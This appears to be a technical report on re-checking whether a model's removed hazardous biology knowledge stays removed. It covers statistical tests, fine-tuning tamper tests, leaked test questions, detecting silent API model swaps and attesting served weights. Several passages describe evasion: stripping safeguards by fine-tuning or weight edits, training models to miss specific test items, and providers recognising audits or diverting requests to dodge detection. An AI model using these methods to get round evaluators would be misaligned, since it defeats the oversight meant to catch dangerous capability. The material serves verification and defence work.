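Treating the two scores as independent wastes information. Some questions are easier than others, and two versions of one model will often get the same ones right. A paired comparison ignores the questions on which the versions agree and counts only those where one is right and the other wrong. If g is the share of questions the new version gains and l the share it loses, the rise is g − l and its standard error is

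√[(g + l − (g − l)²) / n]

When the versions differ on 10 per cent of the questions, the standard error falls from 1.74 to about 0.89 points, and the alarm threshold falls to 1.5 points. The test then has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise of 2.2 points, down from 4.3. If the versions differ on 20 per cent of the questions, it has the same chance of detecting a rise of 3.1 points.

Pairing may help less than this with a model that scores close to chance, because it is mostly guessing and a little fine-tuning could change many of its guesses. If two models guessed independently, one would be right and the other wrong on about 38 per cent of the questions, and pairing would gain nothing. The verifier can calculate the actual figure once both models have answered. With access to the answer probabilities, the verifier could also compare how likely each model was to choose the correct answer,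 which may reveal a small shift before any answer changes.

Pairing alone can't make the test sensitive to a one-point rise. Even if the versions differed on only 10 per cent of the questions, detecting that rise would take about 6,200 questions in total.

### Twenty updates and a likely false alarm

A 5 per cent error rate is reasonable for one check but not for a long series. If a developer ships 20 harmless updates and the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is

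1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

The verifier could set a stricter limit, with a false-alarm rate of 0.25 per cent per check, to keep the chance of any false alarm across all 20 checks near 5 per cent. But the unpaired test would then have 80 per cent power only for rises of about 6.3 points or more. The verifier would interrupt the developer less often but miss more real changes.

The tiered procedure makes this choice easier because an alarm triggers more testing rather than voiding the verdict. With 20 updates a year and a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm on each, the verifier should expect one false alarm a year. A few weeks of expert work on that version may be justified to keep the more sensitive limit.

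An intermediate step that takes less work is to repeat the comparison on fresh questions and escalate only if the score crosses the limit again. Two false alarms in a row have a probability of 0.05 × 0.05, so the chance of any unnecessary escalation in 20 updates falls to about 5 per cent. But a real rise must also show up twice. If each comparison detects it 80 per cent of the time, both detect it only 64 per cent of the time, so the second set of questions should be larger than the first.

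### Ten small rises

Many developers would naturally compare each version with the one before. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) offers a template for keeping a safety argument current through updates. The template requires "no statistically significant degradation compared to prior version", or to some other system, on safety benchmarks.

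Comparing each version only with the previous one can miss slow drift. Suppose the measured score rises by one point at each of ten updates. Each rise is below both the 2.9-point limit and the paired limit of 1.5 points, so all ten versions pass, even though the score has risen from 26 to 36 per cent. The test would almost always have detected a rise of that size in a single update.

Real scores would be less regular. If the true rise were one point, the measured rise would exceed the 2.9-point limit about 14 per cent of the time, so ten such rises might well set off an alarm. But the verifier would expect occasional false alarms anyway, and a repeat test against the previous version would usually pass.

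Each version should therefore be compared with the model that the verifier originally tested. In the example, the measured rise over the March model crosses the limit at the third update. The unpaired test would detect a true three-point rise about half the time and a five-point rise about 90 per cent of the time. The comparison with the previous version is still worth recording because it helps identify which update caused the change.

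With a single baseline, pairing will help less over time, because later versions will agree with the March model on fewer questions as they move away from it. Any random error in the March model's score also affects every later check. If the March model happened to score below its true ability, every later version would seem to have regained more of the capability than it had, and false alarms would come in clusters. The verifier can correct for this by running the stored March weights on additional questions.

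The usual test is also flawed because failing to find a significant rise doesn't show that there was none. A developer could make a real rise easier to miss by asking fewer questions. With 100 questions and no pairing, a model would pass even with a measured rise of 10 points.

A better test requires evidence that any rise in the score is small. The verifier chooses a margin, say 3 points above the March score, and passes the new version only if the measured rise plus 1.645 standard errors is below that margin. With 1,273 paired questions and 10 per cent disagreement between versions, the measured rise must be under about 1.5 points. Without pairing, it must be under about 0.1 points, so about half of unchanged models would fail. The rule gives a developer who wants to pass a reason to pay for a larger test. Lee, Zhu and colleagues already use this kind of rule, called a non-inferiority test,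 in a separate template for comparing a new system with an accepted alternative.

### Chains of "similarly safe" models in the EU

The EU's Code lets a developer do less work on a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, gives the example of a developer that trains Opus, Sonnet and Haiku together, shows that Opus is safe and applies similar mitigations to Sonnet. Could the developer then use Sonnet as the reference for another model, and that model as the reference for the next?

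Appendix 2 appears to forbid using a model that took the reduced route as a reference model, because a reference model released since the Code came out must have completed the full assessment. The appendix's mention of the "exempted and/or reduced parts" of a reduced-route model's assessment supports this reading. Every model on the reduced route must therefore be compared with a fully assessed model or one that predates the Code.

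Capability can still drift upward in larger steps, because a later model that completes a full assessment can become the new reference even if it is somewhat more capable than the old one. That makes sense for the Code, which is about whether a risk is acceptable, but a removal claim needs the original baseline. The Code also lets developers disregard minor capability increases that don't materially raise the risk, but it sets no numerical threshold. It does call for a "sufficiently wide safety margin" for measurement error, which the calculations above suggest would have to be very wide on a test of 100 questions.

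### Fine-tuning a copy of each version

No black-box test run before an update can guarantee how a model will behave afterward, so the deeper tests should include some fine-tuning. Two public software packages handle much of this testing.

*The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025), from FAR.AI, measures how much danger a model's safeguards conceal. It multiplies the model's accuracy on WMDP by the share of dangerous requests the model agrees to answer, then removes the safeguards and measures again. One removal method fine-tunes the model on 51 harmful requests with compliant answers. Another fine-tunes it on 50 or 1,000 harmless examples, to imitate a customer who weakens the safeguards by accident. A third edits the weights, without training, to remove the model's tendency to refuse.

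Removing the safeguards from Llama 3 models barely changed their accuracy on the biology questions, which ranged from about 55 per cent for the smallest model to 85 per cent for the largest. But it raised their compliance with dangerous requests from under 5 per cent in most models to as much as 95 per cent. The safeguards had trained the models to refuse without removing the knowledge.

For a removal claim, the verifier should look at accuracy separately, because the combined score would not distinguish a model that had become more knowledgeable from one that had become more compliant. If just 51 examples raise a version's accuracy from 26 to 50 per cent, they have almost certainly uncovered suppressed knowledge.

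The toolkit's scoring method would also improve the short comparison. It takes whichever of A, B, C and D the model gives the highest probability, even if the model would have refused to answer. A developer therefore couldn't lower the score just by strengthening the model's refusals.

Dombrowski and colleagues did not test the package on models with removed knowledge or with defences against fine-tuning. It can't fine-tune compressed models, so a verifier would need other software for the March model's 4-bit version. Fine-tuning lowered the quality of answers to harmless questions, typically by 10 to 30 points, and a model damaged this way might fail to show knowledge that a gentler method would recover.

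The other package tracks a model throughout the training. Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TamperTest*, fine-tune all the weights for 500 steps and test the model every 100. At each step t they calculate

(1 − WMDP accuracy) × average accuracy on three general tests

and combine the results over the whole run into one number, the tamper resistance integral. Multiplying the two parts stops a model from scoring well just because it has become useless. TAR, the defence that also wrecked a model's conversation in the experiments by Che and colleagues, came last of eleven models here, at 0.145 in the paper's table and 0.161 in its text.

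The ranking shows why a removal claim needs more evidence than this score. An ordinary Llama model with 3 billion weights and no special defence scored 0.320, almost the same as a defended model with 8 billion (0.321). Each test used 100 questions, far too few to distinguish scores that close. General ability also improves the score, so a capable model with hazardous knowledge can match a weaker model that lacks it.

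The measurements during training are more useful than the combined score. As Dahlgren and Muhamed note, a model that fails at step 400 is much more resistant than one that fails at step 50, even if both reach the same final performance. For unlearned models, the tests should start much earlier than step 100, because some of these models recover within 16 steps. A verifier could test after 5, 10, 20, 50, 100 and 500 steps, and give the March model the same training for comparison. Repeating the run a few times with the data in a different order would show how much of the difference was due to chance.

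A run like this is cheap. With the package's settings, 500 steps use at most 8.2 million tokens, about one thirty-seventh of the amount in the longest attack on the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance*. At the rates Maiwald and colleagues used, chip time for a model with 7 billion weights would cost only a dollar or two. A run of this length is enough to expose barely suppressed knowledge, but it gives little evidence of how long a filtered model would withstand a determined attacker. The verifier should therefore repeat the longer attack less often, at the regular full checks.

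### When the test questions leak

WMDP has been public since 2024, so a later model's training data may include its questions and answers. The model's score would then rise through memorization, and the verifier might suspend a sound verdict. It is more dangerous if the score stays low while related hazardous knowledge remains in the model. A developer could cause this by training the model to get these particular questions wrong, or by filtering out only text that resembles them.

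Test authors often put a canary string, a unique line of meaningless characters, in their files so that developers can find and exclude them. The EU's Code lists respecting canary strings as one way to keep an evaluation valid. But the string works only if the developer looks for it and nobody has copied the questions without it.

Private questions are safer, but they too can leak if the verifier sends them through the developer's API. The Code (artificialintelligenceact.eu) forbids signatories from undermining outside evaluations by storing or analysing test inputs and outputs without the evaluators' express permission. A verifier who doesn't trust the developer would want to run the tests on a separate machine.

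A verifier can't afford to write a new test for every release. WMDP cost about 55 dollars a question to produce, and at that rate replacing all 1,273 biology questions would cost about 70,000 dollars. It is cheaper to write a private set for the short comparisons, replace part of it each year and hold some questions back to confirm alarms. Each set has to be large, because small sets give imprecise scores. With the 122 biology questions that Li and colleagues kept private, a model scoring 26 per cent would have a standard error of 4 percentage points.

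New questions may be harder or easier than the old ones, which is another reason to keep the March weights and not just the March score. With the weights, the verifier can compare both models on the new set. The verifier can also run the public questions as a rough test for leaks. If the new version improves only on the public set, it has probably seen those questions, but if it also improves on the private set, it has probably learned some of the subject and the verifier should escalate.

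The developer should learn as little as possible about the private results. A developer who gets an exact score after every update could keep adjusting the model until the score falls, even without seeing the questions. Reporting only a pass or an alarm slows this down.

### Safety cases that change with the model

A verifier uses a re-check to decide what to do after a change. The developer can also plan for changes before making them, by keeping a safety case up to date. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) listed when and how to update a case after deployment among the questions that still needed research. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) describes a safety case as an ongoing process, not a one-time certification.

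In 2024, Cârlan and colleagues proposed "dynamic" safety cases, in which a change in the evidence leads to a review of the argument based on it. Lee, Zhu and colleagues build on this idea by having the developer set acceptable ranges for a few measurements, record which claim each one supports, and track them as the model changes. For the March model, one claim might be that the weights contain no detailed virology, supported by the filter's records, the paired comparison and the fine-tuning test. A new dataset that failed the filter would put that claim in doubt, even if the model's score hadn't changed.

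Google DeepMind's argument about Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked such links. It covered "immediate successors" within four months, a boundary the reviewers found informal and not tied to anything measurable. They recommend that a safety case state the model version, deployment and capability level it covers, and the events that require a new assessment. They warn that a sound case otherwise "degrades silently" as the system changes.

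### Approving a range of changes in advance

Medical regulators have a more formal arrangement. McDermott+'s *FDA Issues Final Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans for AI-Enabled Devices* explains that US medical device makers generally have to apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) again when a software change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. That would be a heavy burden for makers of AI tools that improve with new data.

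The FDA lets a manufacturer submit a predetermined change control plan with its original application. According to the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the plan should describe the intended changes, the methods for developing, testing and introducing them, and their likely effects. Once the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application for each.

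A similar plan for the March model might contain:

- the permitted changes, such as rounding to 4 bits by a named method, or fine-tuning on text that passes the original filter;
- the changes that fall outside the plan, such as training on flagged text, merging with an outside model or using an unfiltered teacher;
- a limit on the total amount of fine-tuning across all updates;
- the tests for each new version, their limits and who runs them;
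- the evidence that the permitted changes are unlikely to restore the knowledge;
- an expiry date, and what the developer must do if a version fails.

The limit has to cover all updates combined because training accumulates. Ten updates of 30 million tokens each would add up to about as much training as the longest attack in *Deep Ignorance*, although on different text. To test the plan, the verifier could fine-tune copies of the March model up to the limit, using the permitted text closest to the hazardous subject. If the copies didn't regain the knowledge, smaller updates on text further from the subject would be less worrying.

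A plan for an unlearned model would have to require a new test after almost any fine-tuning, because even fine-tuning on harmless text can bring back the removed knowledge. The plan could specify the tests in advance but couldn't replace them.

Re-checking a removal claim differs from re-checking a medical tool in two ways. The maker of a tool that reads X-rays can test each version on images with confirmed diagnoses, and doctors may notice if it starts to miss tumours. A removal claim is about something the model can't do, and the test questions are only a substitute for the real danger. A failure may also go unnoticed until someone misuses the model. A verifier therefore can't rely on user complaints to reveal a bad update, and has to keep testing even when nothing seems wrong.

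Commercial incentives also differ, because a device maker wants the tool to keep doing what the regulator approved, while an AI developer wants each version to be better at science. A model that is better at general biology can more easily learn or work out the removed subject. The reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case raised a similar concern that the company would be working to improve many of the abilities that could undermine its argument.

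Finally, a plan binds only the developer who agreed to it, not the people who download the March model's 4-bit version. The developer has to run the fine-tuning tests for those copies before the release.

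## How an outsider can detect that the model behind an API has changed

A verifier has to notice that the developer has silently updated the March model before they can re-check it. An outsider sees only what the API returns, but several statistical tests can detect such a change from the answers, and the cheapest costs about 14 cents a year.

### Why a name doesn't identify one set of weights

A request to an API includes a model's name, and the company running the API decides which weights process the request. Developers often offer a general name that points to their newest version and a dated or numbered name that should stay with one version, but customers can't tell from the name alone whether it does.

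Companies can also send requests for one model name to different models or copies. A router may send easy requests to a smaller model, or send all requests there at busy times. Some servers may run a compressed copy. Dozens of companies can offer an open-weight model under the same name, each with its own hardware, numerical precision and system prompt.

Concern about changes to the models behind APIs grew in 2023, when Chen, Zaharia and Zou tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. *You've Changed* (Dima, Foulds and colleagues, 2025) recounts that performance shifted markedly between two releases a few months apart, improving on some tasks and worsening on others. OpenAI had labelled those releases as different versions, so the 2023 study showed how much an update can change performance but did not detect a secret update.

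In a more recent case, Together AI, which hosts open-weight models, began sending requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to an entirely different model, Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, on 29 January 2026. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues detected the switch from outside, then found it in the company's public changelog (*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, 2026). Customers who didn't read the changelog would have kept requesting the old model without knowing that their responses came from the new one.

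Some changes are accidental. The same paper notes that infrastructure bugs at Anthropic in 2025 degraded Claude's answers for weeks before anyone detected them, and that at their peak they affected 16 per cent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.

Asking the provider may not confirm whether a model has changed. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) report in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* that they wrote to several providers about suspected changes. Lambda and Nebius AI said they could not share details, and xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply.

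### Comparing two samples

A language model normally chooses its words partly at random, so it can answer the same question in many ways, and one unfamiliar answer doesn't prove that the model has changed. The verifier has to collect many answers from both the API and a reference, then test whether the two samples could have come from the same distribution.

Let P(y | x) be the probability that the reference gives answer y to prompt x, and Q(y | x) the same probability for the API. The test starts from the assumption that

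P(y | x) = Q(y | x) for every x and y

and raises an alarm if the samples would be very unlikely under it. As in the re-check, the verifier sets a false-alarm rate, commonly 5 per cent, and the test's power is its chance of detecting a real difference.

The reference can be either a local copy of the weights or a set of answers that the API gave earlier. A verifier who kept the March weights can generate new reference answers at any time. A verifier who had only API access needs to have saved enough answers in March, because it is impossible to collect more of them later.

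Setting the temperature, which controls randomness, to zero doesn't make the comparison exact, because servers process requests in batches of varying size and on different chips, which slightly alters the calculations.

### The rank test, step by step

Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, designed a test for a verifier who has the reference weights but gets only text from the API. It has five steps:

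1. Choose 100 prompts that look like ordinary traffic. Zhu and colleagues took theirs from real conversations with ChatGPT.
2. Send each prompt to the API once, and generate 100 answers to it with the local model. All answers stop at 30 tokens.
3. Score every answer with the local model. At each position the model ranks its whole vocabulary from most to least likely. The score is the average logarithm of the ranks of the tokens in the answer, so an answer made up entirely of the model's first choices scores zero.
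4. Find where the API's answer falls among the 100 local ones.
5. Test whether these positions, across all the prompts, are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

If the API runs the reference model, its answer comes from the same distribution as the local answers and is equally likely to rank anywhere among them. A different model tends to produce words that are unlikely under the reference model, which pushes its answers towards the top of the ranking.

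For m local answers, the position is

r = (number with a lower score + U × number with the same score) / m

where U is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties. Suppose the API's answer scores higher than 69 of the 100 local answers and ties with two, and U comes out at 0.5. Then r = (69 + 1)/100 = 0.70.

The last step uses the Cramér–von Mises statistic. With n prompts and the positions sorted from lowest to highest, it is

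ω² = 1/(12n) + Σᵢ [(2i − 1)/(2n) − rᵢ]²

The term (2i − 1)/(2n) is where the i-th position would fall if the spread were perfectly even. An example with five prompts shows the difference between a matching model and a substitute:

| | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | ω² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfectly even spread | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.017 |
| API running the reference model | 0.12 | 0.35 | 0.48 | 0.70 | 0.91 | 0.020 |
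| API running another model | 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.849 |

At a 5 per cent false-alarm rate, the limit for ω² is about 0.46 in large samples and slightly lower for five prompts. The second API's value is well above this limit. Real differences are usually much smaller, which is why the test uses 100 prompts.

The test needs 100 answers of 30 tokens each from the API, which cost about 4 cents in total at 12 dollars per million tokens. It also needs 10,000 answers from the local model, which Zhu and colleagues generated on a single graphics card.

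### What the rank test catches

Zhu and colleagues simulated providers that sent some share of requests to a substitute model and the rest to the real one. They averaged the test's power over all shares from 0 to 100 per cent. A test that flagged substitution no more often than its 5 per cent false-alarm rate would score 0.05.

They compared the rank test with Model Equality Testing (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024), an earlier method based on the similarity between answers. Both tests used 100 API answers.

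| What the API really ran | Rank test | Model Equality Testing |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B at 4 bits | 0.39 | 0.21 |
| Llama 3.2 3B at 4 bits | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| Mistral 7B at 4 bits | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| Gemma 2 9B at 8 bits | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Llama 3.2 3B at 8 bits | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| Mistral 7B at 8 bits | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| Gemma or Mistral with a hidden jailbreak prompt | 0.86–0.90 | 0.75–0.82 |

The rank test was also the stronger of the two when the provider substituted a completely different model.

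Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned adapters on 500 examples and detected the change within the first pass through the data, which takes about 16 steps. Che and colleagues undid state-of-the-art unlearning with about as many steps of fine-tuning. The models and training settings differed, but the test can at least detect retraining on that scale.

Neither test could reliably detect 8-bit copies. This may matter less than it seems for removal claims, because in experiments by Zhang and colleagues, rounding to 8 bits brought back almost none of the novels that models had been made to forget.

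Zhu and colleagues also tried the tests on commercial services. The rank test rarely flagged the same model running on a different type of chip, but it flagged Llama answers from two providers, Nebius and Novita, in more than 96 per cent of trials. It rarely flagged Mistral on Hugging Face's service, whereas Model Equality Testing flagged it every time because each answer was missing a space at the start. When the researchers restored the space, Model Equality Testing flagged Mistral in only 21 per cent of trials.

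The rank test needs the real weights, so Zhu and colleagues describe it as limited to open models. It would work equally well for a verifier who had kept a closed model's weights under an agreement with the developer.

### Model Equality Testing

Gao and colleagues don't need the weights if they have earlier answers from the API. They compare answers token by token and count the positions where two answers match. The test statistic, called the maximum mean discrepancy, is

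average match within the reference sample + average match within the API sample − 2 × average match between the samples

Suppose two reference answers to the same prompt match in 12 positions on average, two API answers also match in 12, and a reference answer and an API answer match in only 9. The statistic is 12 + 12 − 2 × 9 = 6. If both samples came from the same model, it would be close to zero. To see whether 6 could be due to chance, the verifier repeatedly shuffles all the answers into two random groups and recalculates the statistic.

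With 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each, Gao and colleagues' test had a median power of 77.4 per cent against compressed and watermarked models. It was much weaker at telling 16-bit weights from 32-bit ones. It detected fine-tuning more than half the time after a single pass of 42 steps at a low learning rate, even when the model was fine-tuned on computer code and tested on Wikipedia text. A verifier therefore has a chance of detecting fine-tuning without guessing the subject of the new training data.

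In summer 2024, researchers tested 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's Llama models (each one model as served by one provider) to see whether their answers matched those of Meta's published weights. Eleven didn't match, and some differed more from the published weights than a completely different model would have. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

### Watching features of the text

Dima and colleagues use even simpler evidence. They ask a model for thousands of fictional reviews, news stories and tweets, then measure features such as word count, emotional tone and how well GPT-2, a small, old model, predicts the text. For each feature, they compare the distributions before and after a possible model change with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between the two cumulative curves.

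One test of the method used mixtures of text from two OpenAI models, one the successor of the other. With 22,000 texts in each sample, the predictability measure did not detect a change in which 1 per cent of the texts came from the other model, but it detected a change of 4 percentage points.

The method needs no weights or probabilities, and it can show how the writing has changed. But the 22,000 texts came to between 2.4 and 6.2 million tokens for these two models. At 12 dollars per million tokens, that would cost about 28 to 75 dollars, which is expensive for a check that a verifier might want to run every day.

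### Watching the probabilities

Some APIs return the log probabilities of the most likely tokens along with the text. If a model's probability of answering "yes" falls from 0.70 to 0.69, a verifier would need thousands of answers to detect the change from the text alone, but can see it directly in the log probabilities.

In the log-probability study, Chauvin and colleagues send the letter "x" and ask for one token in reply. They do this ten times, average the log probability of each token, and compare the averages with earlier ones. They shuffle the samples, as Gao and colleagues do, to judge whether the difference is due to chance.

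This was sensitive enough to detect one step of ordinary fine-tuning. Hourly checks of a model would cost 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1 prices, compared with 146 dollars for Model Equality Testing. Adapter training was harder to detect because it changed the weights much less. In one small model, 256 steps of adapter training changed them about as much as one step of full fine-tuning. Restoring removed knowledge with an adapter might therefore be harder to detect than restoring it with full fine-tuning.

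The researchers followed 189 endpoints for up to several months each and found 37 suspected changes, or about 0.86 per endpoint per year. All but three affected open-weight models, whose users might reasonably expect stability.

The method's main weakness is that it needs log probabilities, and only 23 per cent of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a large marketplace for model APIs, returned them. A provider can also refuse the short requests it uses. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from its GPT-4.1 models when accessed through OpenRouter.

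### Prompts where two words are tied

The 2026 study, which shares several authors with the log-probability study, gets similar sensitivity from text alone. It relies on "border inputs", prompts for which the model's two likeliest next tokens are almost exactly tied. If the first token's raw score is higher than the second's by d, and the temperature is T, the model picks the first with probability

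1 / (1 + e^(−d/T))

When d is zero, each token comes up half the time. If a small update raises d to 0.01, the first token's probability at T = 1 rises from 0.5 to 0.5025, which is almost impossible to notice. At T = 0.001, it rises to 0.99995. On an ordinary prompt, where one token is already well ahead, the model would give the same answer before and after the update.

To find border inputs, the verifier sends random short prompts three times each at the lowest temperature and keeps those whose answers differ. It then collects fifty more answers to each of these prompts as a baseline. Later checks need only three answers to each of five prompts.

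Chauvin and colleagues found at least one border input on 78 per cent of 131 endpoints. In their benchmark, the method had a 90 per cent chance of scoring a changed model higher than an unchanged one, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. When the change was a single step of fine-tuning, the chance was 87 per cent. Hourly checks would cost about $2.20 a year. They monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days and found eight lasting changes, including the one at Together AI.

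| Method | Access needed | Smallest change detected in the studies above | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank test | Reference weights, API text | First pass of adapter training, about 16 steps | 100 API answers and 10,000 local ones |
| Model Equality Testing | Earlier answers or weights, API text | 42 steps of fine-tuning, more than half the time | Under $1 per audit |
| Text features | Earlier texts, API text | 4 per cent of texts from another model | 22,000 texts per sample |
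| Log-probability tracking | Earlier probabilities, API probabilities | One step of full fine-tuning | $0.14 a year, hourly |
| Border inputs | Earlier answers, API text at lowest temperature | One step of fine-tuning, less reliably | $2.20 a year, hourly |

The entries aren't strictly comparable because each team chose its own models and changes to test. The two cheapest methods suit constant monitoring best, while the rank test is better for an occasional audit by someone who doesn't trust the provider.

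### How a provider can escape detection

A provider that recognises a test can send it to the original model and everything else to the substitute. A stream of requests containing only "x" would be easy to spot. To avoid recognition, the rank test uses ordinary conversation, with each question sent once, but Zhu and colleagues did not try it against a provider that knew exactly how it worked.

A simpler way for a provider to evade detection is to answer some requests, chosen at random, with a different model. According to Zhu and colleagues, Cai and colleagues showed in 2025 that this can work, as can compressing the model or recognising benchmark questions. If a provider diverts 1 per cent of requests at random, a verifier who sends 100 has a 37 per cent chance of never reaching the substitute (0.99¹⁰⁰).

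Honest providers can also trigger false alarms, because they choose different temperatures, system prompts and penalties for repeated words. In *API-TAIL*, Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026) set the alarm limits of several tests high enough to tolerate these choices. When they then diverted 10 per cent of 200 short requests to another model, their adapted versions of the rank test and Model Equality Testing never raised an alarm.

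Their own test calculates how surprising each answer is to the reference model, compared with what the model itself would expect to write:

z = Σₜ (sₜ − Hₜ) / √(Σₜ σₜ²)

Here sₜ is the surprise at token t, Hₜ its expected value and σₜ² its variance. The test finds the single temperature that brings the scores of the whole batch closest to zero, which accounts for most differences in settings. It then counts the answers that still score above 3. For short answers from one Qwen model, the limit was seven in 200. If the provider sends 10 per cent of requests to a substitute model, about 20 of the 200 answers come from it, and the test flags a change if at least eight answers in total score above 3.

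At that rate of diversion, the test had a power of at least 0.69 in 13 of 16 settings. The false alarm rate stayed below 7 per cent on 26 honest endpoints. An audit cost less than 16 cents in API charges and took a few minutes on one chip. These results come from a company testing its own method against rival methods it had adapted itself.

The hardest substitute to detect was the previous release of the same model. When Mei and colleagues used answers from the developer's own platform, with long responses and default settings, the test's power never exceeded 0.07, even with a quarter of 400 requests diverted to the older release. They did not test a complete replacement, which should be easier to detect. Still, a silent update is most likely to involve two neighbouring versions from the same developer.

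*KBF* (2026) describes a way to check resellers without access to the model's weights. The method finds questions that the developer's official API answers consistently, then asks the suspect service the same questions. It detected all 155 substitutions in its tests, with no false alarms in 16 controls. Because it uses the official API as its reference, it can't show that the developer has changed the model behind that API.

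### A change in the model is not a return of the capability

All these tests look for differences in output, whatever the cause. New chips, a new system prompt or a missing space can trigger one, and log-probability tracking can't distinguish an infrastructure change from new weights. The size of the difference in output is also a poor guide to the difference in ability. When Gao and colleagues compared providers on programming problems, their distance measure explained only about 39 per cent of the variation in accuracy gaps. Some pairs of providers differed greatly in their text but hardly at all in accuracy.

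An alarm therefore means only that the March verdict may no longer apply to the model customers are using. That is a reason to start the re-check, but an alarm can't show that the model has regained hazardous knowledge.

A missed change may be more serious. A provider could send only virology questions to a model that knows the subject, and a test built from everyday conversation would miss this. The verifier can add biology prompts, but a dishonest provider can recognise these more easily. A developer could also replace the March model with one of the exact twins that Bakman and colleagues describe, and no comparison of answers could detect that swap. Ruling it out requires evidence about the weights, such as hardware attestation.

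In the hypothetical case, a verifier with the March weights could run the rank test on the API every week. At a 5 per cent false-alarm rate, this would produce two or three false alarms a year, so the verifier should repeat the test before acting on one. If the repeat test confirmed the December alarm, the verifier would ask the new model the hazardous biology questions. The verifier should also ask those questions on a regular schedule, even without an alarm, because an update that restores the knowledge may barely change the model's other answers.

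## How a verdict is tied to particular weights and their descendants

Comparing an API's answers over time can show that a model has probably changed, but not which weights are running. To establish that, a verdict has to identify the tested weights exactly, and the developer has to prove that it serves the same ones. Recent assessments of OpenAI's models did not meet both requirements.

### Two checkpoints of GPT-5.5

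A checkpoint is a copy of a model's weights saved during training. From 2 to 9 April 2026, SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, assessed two checkpoints of GPT-5.5 before OpenAI released the model. OpenAI switched off the API's filter for biological content during the assessment. SecureBio ran its four knowledge tests only on the later checkpoint, but three of its biologists spent about 22 hours questioning both.

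SecureBio did not explain in its report how either checkpoint related to the released model. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the checkpoints "differ slightly from the deployed model", and SecureBio planned to repeat its tests on the deployed one. OpenAI did not describe the difference.

A later score suggests that the difference may have mattered. On World-Class Bio, a set of 96 questions about biology that only a handful of specialists know, the April checkpoint scored 53.2 per cent. OpenAI's system card for the next model, GPT-5.6, put GPT-5.5 at 59.7 per cent. The checkpoint refused 4.9 per cent of the time, but leaving out those answers would raise its score to about 56 per cent at most, so refusals can't explain the whole gap. The rest could come from different weights, settings or scoring, and the published figures don't show which. If OpenAI had claimed that GPT-5.5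 lacked biological knowledge, which it did not, a rise of 6.5 points would be reason enough to suspend that verdict.

The UK government's AI Security Institute had similar trouble. It found a jailbreak that defeated GPT-5.5's safeguards against hacking requests, and OpenAI then changed the safeguards. The institute couldn't confirm that the final version worked because OpenAI had given it a misconfigured copy.

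For GPT-5.6 Sol, evaluators received something closer to the released model. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* gives results for a checkpoint "stated to be the representative launch candidate". METR (2026), another evaluation organisation, reported having API access to the final checkpoint. Both descriptions depend on what OpenAI told the evaluators. The principles that SecureBio follows call for testing models as close to their deployed form as possible and disclosing the configurations and dates, but not for a record that identifies the weights.

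A model's name can't replace such a record, because one name can cover more than one version at a time. When OpenAI released new versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna in August, it kept the July versions running in its Codex and Work products.

The same weights can also perform differently depending on how they are run. GPT-5.5 Pro is the same model as GPT-5.5, with a setting that uses more parallel computation for each answer. It scored 39.26 per cent on OpenAI's biochemistry test, compared with 32.32 per cent for the standard version.

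### Linking the verdict to the served model

Text alone is weak evidence of which weights produced it. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025), classifiers trained to distinguish the output of four models from that of their 8-bit copies did no better than guessing. Cai and colleagues suggested that protected hardware could prove which weights produced the text.

The proof starts with a hash, a short string that a standard function computes from a file of any size. The hash of the March model's 14 gigabytes of 16-bit weights would be 64 characters long. Changing a single weight changes the hash completely, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same hash. An exact twin of the March model, of the kind Bakman and colleagues describe, would give the same answers but have a different hash.

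Four steps connect the hash to the model that customers use:

1. The verifier hashes the weights during the evaluation. This fixes which weights the verdict covers, provided that the verifier hashes the copy that actually answers the questions. A verifier who tests through an API can only write down the hash that the developer supplies.
2. The verifier signs the hash together with the verdict. The signature proves that the verifier issued this verdict for these weights and that nobody has altered it since. Users have to trust the verifier's judgement and its care with the signing key.
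3. The developer loads the weights into protected hardware, which encrypts its memory so that even the machine's operator can't read or alter what is running. The hardware measures the server software, and the software hashes the weights it has loaded. Users have to trust the chip's maker and the software, which outsiders can inspect if the developer publishes it.
4. The hardware sends users an attestation, a signed statement containing the software measurement and the hash of the weights. It also contains a random number chosen by the user, so the developer can't reuse an old statement. If the hash matches the one in the verdict, the server has loaded the weights that the verifier tested.

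Imamura (2026), in *Attestable Audit*, outlines such a chain for a secret model running on open-source server software, although the working prototype checks only a Python script. In *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026), the server hashes the weights, including any adapter, once at start-up and puts the same hash into every later attestation. It also links each answer to the system prompt, one of the settings.

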